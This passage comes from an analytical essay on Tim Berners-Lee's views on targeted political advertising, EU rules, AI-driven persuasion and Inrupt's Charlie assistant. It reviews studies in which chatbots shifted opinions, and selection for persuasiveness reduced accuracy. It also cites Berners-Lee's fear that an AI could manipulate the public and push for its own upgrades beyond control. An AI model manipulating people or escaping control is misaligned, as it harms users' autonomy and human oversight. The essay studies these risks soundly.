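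Berners-Lee's 2017 letter also mentioned adverts meant to keep people away from the polls. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), Kim, Dahlke and colleagues recorded the Facebook adverts that thousands of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election and matched them to official voting records. They identified 59,771 adverts that discouraged voting, all from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the authorities. Non-white voters in battleground states received more of them, especially in counties where minorities were the majority.

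People who saw such adverts were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not, and the gap was much wider among the groups the adverts targeted. But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the same people only with those who had seen no political adverts, so the overall effect on turnout is uncertain. The study provides stronger evidence that hidden sponsors were telling selected groups not to vote and that the public could not see this happening.

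### From a pause to a law

Berners-Lee took a harder line on political advertising in November 2019, when he asked Mark Zuckerberg to stop targeted political adverts on Facebook before Britain's general election. He told the BBC that it was "not fair to risk democracy" by allowing adverts that promote false ideas just before an election "and then disappear", as Citi Newsroom reported. In a New York Times article the same month, *I Invented the World Wide Web. Here’s How We Can Fix It*, Berners-Lee (2019) called on governments to impose "an immediate ban on targeted political advertising".

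Mozilla Foundation's *Open letter to Google and Facebook* (2019), from researchers and campaigners, went further and asked both companies to stop hosting any political adverts in the UK until after the election. Twitter had already announced a complete ban in October, and Google restricted targeting but still let campaigns place adverts beside particular kinds of content, according to The Week's *Google political ad ban* (2019). Nigel Shadbolt, who founded the Open Data Institute with Berners-Lee, cited precedents for a temporary block but warned that it could silence smaller campaign groups and was not a long-term solution.

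The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) restricts most of the steps Berners-Lee describes, through strict conditions instead of a ban. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

| Step | EU rule for online political adverts |
|---|---|
| Collection | People must give explicit, separate consent before anyone uses their data to target them |
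| Resale | Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person directly |
| Profiling | No profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions |
| Choice of audience | The advert must come with details of the groups it targets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Delivery | The advert must come with the number of people who receive it, and a public repository must keep it for seven years |

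The regulation doesn't restrict the content of adverts, so the mayor could still make both promises. But her opponents could find the two adverts in the repository and see who had received each. If the repository works, this answers the secrecy objection more precisely than a ban would. The European Commission launched only a pilot version on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

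Telling people that an advert is targeted at them may not fully protect them from persuasion. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on adverts tailored to the viewer's personality. The tailored adverts kept their persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

The largest sellers of these adverts left before the rules took effect. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, according to PPC Land (2025). Meta followed on 6 October 2025. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and said the limits on targeting would leave it with a product that did not work for advertisers or users. It also said it had no guarantee that regulators would accept a redesigned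 service.

Europe has therefore lost more political advertising than Berners-Lee's ban would have removed, since his ban would have allowed political adverts that everyone sees. Meta also stopped adverts on social issues, so charities and small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach people, much as Shadbolt had feared. Parties can still post for free, but they depend on the feed to reach anyone beyond their followers, so they have more reason to write the angry posts that engagement ranking favours.

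## What he fears and hopes from generative AI

Berners-Lee fears that generative AI will learn to manipulate the public. He also hopes it will give each person an assistant that works for them, using personal data they control. Recent experiments support his fear by showing that chatbots can shift people's political views in a few minutes. But the chatbots need very little personal data to do this, so control over data would protect people less than he suggests.

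### An AI that learns to persuade

In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn’t be afraid of AI*, an essay for the publisher of his memoir, Berners-Lee is more specific about AI's dangers than in the 2024 letter, which didn't explain how AI had made the web's problems worse. An AI running a company's public relations, he writes, "could learn to be persuasive to the point of manipulating the public". One running the whole company could pursue goals that harm humanity, and argue for upgrades to itself until nobody could control it.

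The public relations example resembles his account of feeds. The Macedonian website owners found out by trial and error which headlines made money. An AI could run the same trials in thousands of conversations at once and keep whatever worked, even if nobody told it to deceive people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. Chatbots then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the model rated highest. With open-source chatbots, this added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points, a small drop, but one that occurred without anyone training the system to be less truthful.

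Berners-Lee wants an international laboratory like CERN, where leading scientists could try to build a superintelligence and contain it so that it can't "just go out and persuade people to let it run the world", as PC Gamer reported. He would also like an equivalent of W3C for AI. But when an interviewer asked whether anyone could get AI companies to accept limits, he replied, "It's really hard. I don't see it happening" (The Verge's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web*).

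He also worries about personal data. He told AFP that AI companies train their models on the huge amount of data on the web, and John Bruce, Inrupt's chief executive, added that the models have had "unfettered access to everybody's data", according to New Vision. People also tell chatbots things they would never post. A data wallet could limit what a chatbot learns from its users, but it can't remove data that companies have already used for training.

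### A web that machines can read

Some of his optimism about AI comes from an older project, the Semantic Web, which he promoted for years. The idea was to publish information in a form that software can use directly. A band might announce on its website that it is playing in Leeds on Friday. Semantic markup would also label the place and the date, so a program could add the concert to someone's calendar.

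In the interview with The Verge, Berners-Lee said the project had partly succeeded, through public databases and through Schema.org, a set of labels that websites add to help search engines interpret their pages. Nobody had built software to extract such data from ordinary pages. "Now AI will do that," he said, and he expects AI systems to exchange the results with one another.

The interviewer, Nilay Patel, objected that the Semantic Web had depended on persuading people to open their databases, while AI companies take what they want. Berners-Lee answered that the web's protocols could carry rules about who may use a page and demands for payment, and that HTTP, the system browsers use to request pages, already has a "payment required" code. He didn't claim that AI companies would obey. Nothing he said in the interview was as confident as its headline, that he doesn't think AI will destroy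 the web. He called the new AI browsers exciting, then worried about who would pay for the pages they read.

### Where the advertising money goes

Berners-Lee told a Financial Times summit in London that if language models read the pages and people just ask the models, "the whole ad-based business model of the web starts to fall apart" (MediaPost's *Tim Berners-Lee Warns AI May Make Web's Ad Model 'Fall Apart'*). Suppose a local newspaper earns a penny from adverts each time a parent opens its guide to school admissions. If parents all ask a chatbot that has read the guide instead, the newspaper earns nothing and has less reason to update it, even though the chatbot's answers still depend on it.

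He blames advertising for both clickbait and addictive feeds, but the collapse he forecasts concerns pages that people reach through links and searches. It would hurt anyone who lives off misleading headlines, as the Macedonians did. It may do less harm to Instagram, because someone scrolling there usually isn't looking for an answer and sees the adverts in the feed itself. The sites he most objects to could therefore outlast the newspapers.

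The incentive could also move into chatbots. *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (Reisman, 2026) argues that AI is already taking over some of social media's role in filtering information. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest plans, and said the adverts would not influence the answers. That promise addresses the risk that advertisers could pay to influence answers, but a company that sells adverts beside a conversation still earns more when the conversation lasts longer.

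Chatbots can also build very detailed profiles. In May 2026, OpenAI and the data company Plaid announced a feature that lets people connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, according to Bruce (2026) in *Charlie*. Bruce quotes Bob Hedges, a former Visa executive, who warns that AI companies are collecting such data for future marketing. Neither man is neutral, since Bruce sells a competing product and Hedges advises Inrupt.

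Chatbot companies have less incentive than Facebook did to keep users online, because they also sell subscriptions, one of the alternative revenue models Berners-Lee proposed in 2017. A subscriber who gets a good answer in a minute costs less to serve than one who chats for an hour. His complaint about feeds would apply most to the free versions, which make money from users' attention.

### One question through Charlie

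Berners-Lee's main hope for AI is an assistant like Charlie, which is also his clearest example of the intention economy. In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagined Charlie planning a vegan meal for Bob's relatives and assessing offers for Bob's art while Bob rides an exercise bike. When Bob asks whom it works for, Charlie replies, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." Because Bob trusts Charlie, he gives it his financial, health and social data, which makes Charlie more useful and increases his trust.

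Berners-Lee co-founded Inrupt, which is now building the assistant, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends.

His example in Barcelona was a runner who asks which shoes to buy. Charlie would know from the runner's pod that they are training for a half marathon, how many miles they run each week, and whether they run on roads or trails, as Nextgov reported. Charlie doesn't have to answer alone. It can pass the question to a larger model such as ChatGPT or Claude, after deciding what that model needs to know. Bruce describes it as selecting the relevant data, removing anything that identifies the person and replacing other personal details with anonymous equivalents. With invented details, the runner's data might be treated like this:

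| In the runner's pod | What Charlie does | What the outside model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name and home address | Removes them | Nothing |
| Half marathon in Leeds on 11 October | Replaces it with something similar | A half marathon in the autumn |
| Runs 23 miles a week | Alters the figure slightly | Runs about 25 miles a week |
| Trains on roads | Passes it on | Trains on roads |
| Bank balance and family photographs | Leaves them in the pod | Nothing |

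Charlie then asks for the runner's consent and sends the question. The outside model returns a recommendation, perhaps for a cushioned road shoe, and Charlie saves the exchange in the runner's own data store. The runner could take the next question to another company's model without explaining everything again.

Charlie could round the mileage without harming the advice, but it couldn't obscure a rare foot condition without making the advice worse. The details that most improve an answer can also make a person easy to recognise. Berners-Lee told The Verge that, ideally, both the data and the AI's processing would stay on the user's own device. By that standard, sending even disguised details to an outside model is a compromise.

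Berners-Lee said in Barcelona, "Claude doesn't understand anything about you, but Charlie does." That contrast is out of date, because ChatGPT and Claude both store information about their users and tailor answers to it, as Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade*. Charlie's advantage would instead be a memory that the user controls and can take elsewhere.

The public can't yet try Charlie. Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* says the company is working with selected businesses and governments, which will offer it to their customers and citizens. A contributor to the Solid community forum thread *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid* liked the idea but had not seen how Charlie worked, and doubted that Inrupt's wallets were really Solid.

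### Whom Charlie works for

In a March 2025 Financial Times article, Berners-Lee wrote that AI agents must "really work for you" for society to avoid repeating the worst mistakes of social media (quoted in Inrupt's *The Web’s Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone*, 2025). He has compared Charlie to a lawyer, who has a legal duty to the client (Fortune, 2023).

Inrupt's sales pitch to banks is harder to reconcile with this. Bruce writes that Charlie works for "both the bank and the consumer", and offers banks a "new high-engagement consumer channel". Their interests often coincide, but not when a customer asks Charlie whether to move their savings to a rival bank. A lawyer who also worked for the other side would have to withdraw. Berners-Lee might also be uneasy about "high-engagement" as a selling point, given what he says about feeds.

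The conflict matters because Charlie would know so much. Schneier, a security expert who joined Inrupt in 2019, argues in *Privacy for Agentic AI* that any useful AI assistant needs extensive access and therefore a great deal of trust.

### How little personal data persuasion needs

A 2025 study in Science by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that chatbots don't persuade people mainly by using personal information about them, which would limit the pod's value as a defence. The study's 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would raise this to 15.9 points.

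Personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect. Depending on the version, the AI received either the person's initial opinion and reasons, or these plus details such as age, gender and party. Asking the AI to use facts and evidence helped far more, making it 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. But this instruction also made some of the best models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate.

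In a Nature study published the same month, Lin and colleagues found smaller effects when the subject was a presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but those for right-leaning candidates were less so. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment can't show how persuasive an AI would be if people didn't know its purpose.

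Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in effectiveness between arguments that an AI tailored to each person's stated preferences and untailored ones, as Yazan and colleagues point out. Tailoring had looked like the AI's most effective technique until Lin and colleagues added a group that received untailored arguments.

In their own trial, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it had no information about the user. Explaining the arguments through the user's work or hobbies made it less persuasive unless its tone was also warm, and even then it did no better than the neutral, untailored version. With every version, most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. The tailoring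 was rather clumsy because the assistant told people it was basing its explanation on their background.

Some evidence points the other way. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite earlier research in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personalities influenced them more than unmatched ones. In their own experiment at Google DeepMind, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to make them feel close to the AI, but personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice.

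The persuasion trials also gave the AI only a few facts about each person. A company with years of someone's messages, purchases and health records might find arguments that these chatbots could not. Berners-Lee may still be right to fear detailed profiles, but an AI can already persuade people without them.

Newer trials show how AI changes people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them.

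The experiment closest to Berners-Lee's public relations example was about fundraising. Each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. A company could also use the AI's persuasive skill to promote a bad cause.

The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, though people who talk to a chatbot every day could be more exposed. The participants had also agreed to join a paid study, and many voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

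### Checking what comes back

These results show a gap in Charlie's design, which filters what leaves the pod but not the answer that comes back. If the runner asks about a proposed charge for driving into the city, Charlie could remove their name, job and address, and the outside model could still send back 300 words of one-sided argument.

The best reply on Berners-Lee's behalf is that an agent loyal to its user could also check the answer. Charlie already sits between the user and the outside model, so it could look up each claim before passing it on. This is technically plausible. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. People need the help, since participants in the 2026 trials were largely unable to tell when the AI gave them false information.

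Fact-checking alone wouldn't be enough, because accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. An AI can mislead someone with 37 true statements that all favour the same side. Charlie would also have to find the opposing case, or cut the answer to a few points that the user has time to think about. The 2026 trials give some reason to expect that shorter answers would help, since limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its effect by 4.2 points.

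Neither Bruce's article nor Inrupt's product page describes Charlie doing any of this. Doing so would also give Charlie more power, because an assistant that selects which claims its user sees could manipulate that user more easily than the outside model could. The pod would not prevent this, because Charlie has permission to read it. A legal duty of loyalty, which Berners-Lee has wanted for Charlie from the start, would address the danger more directly, but it would have to bind the bank or other organisation that runs the assistant.
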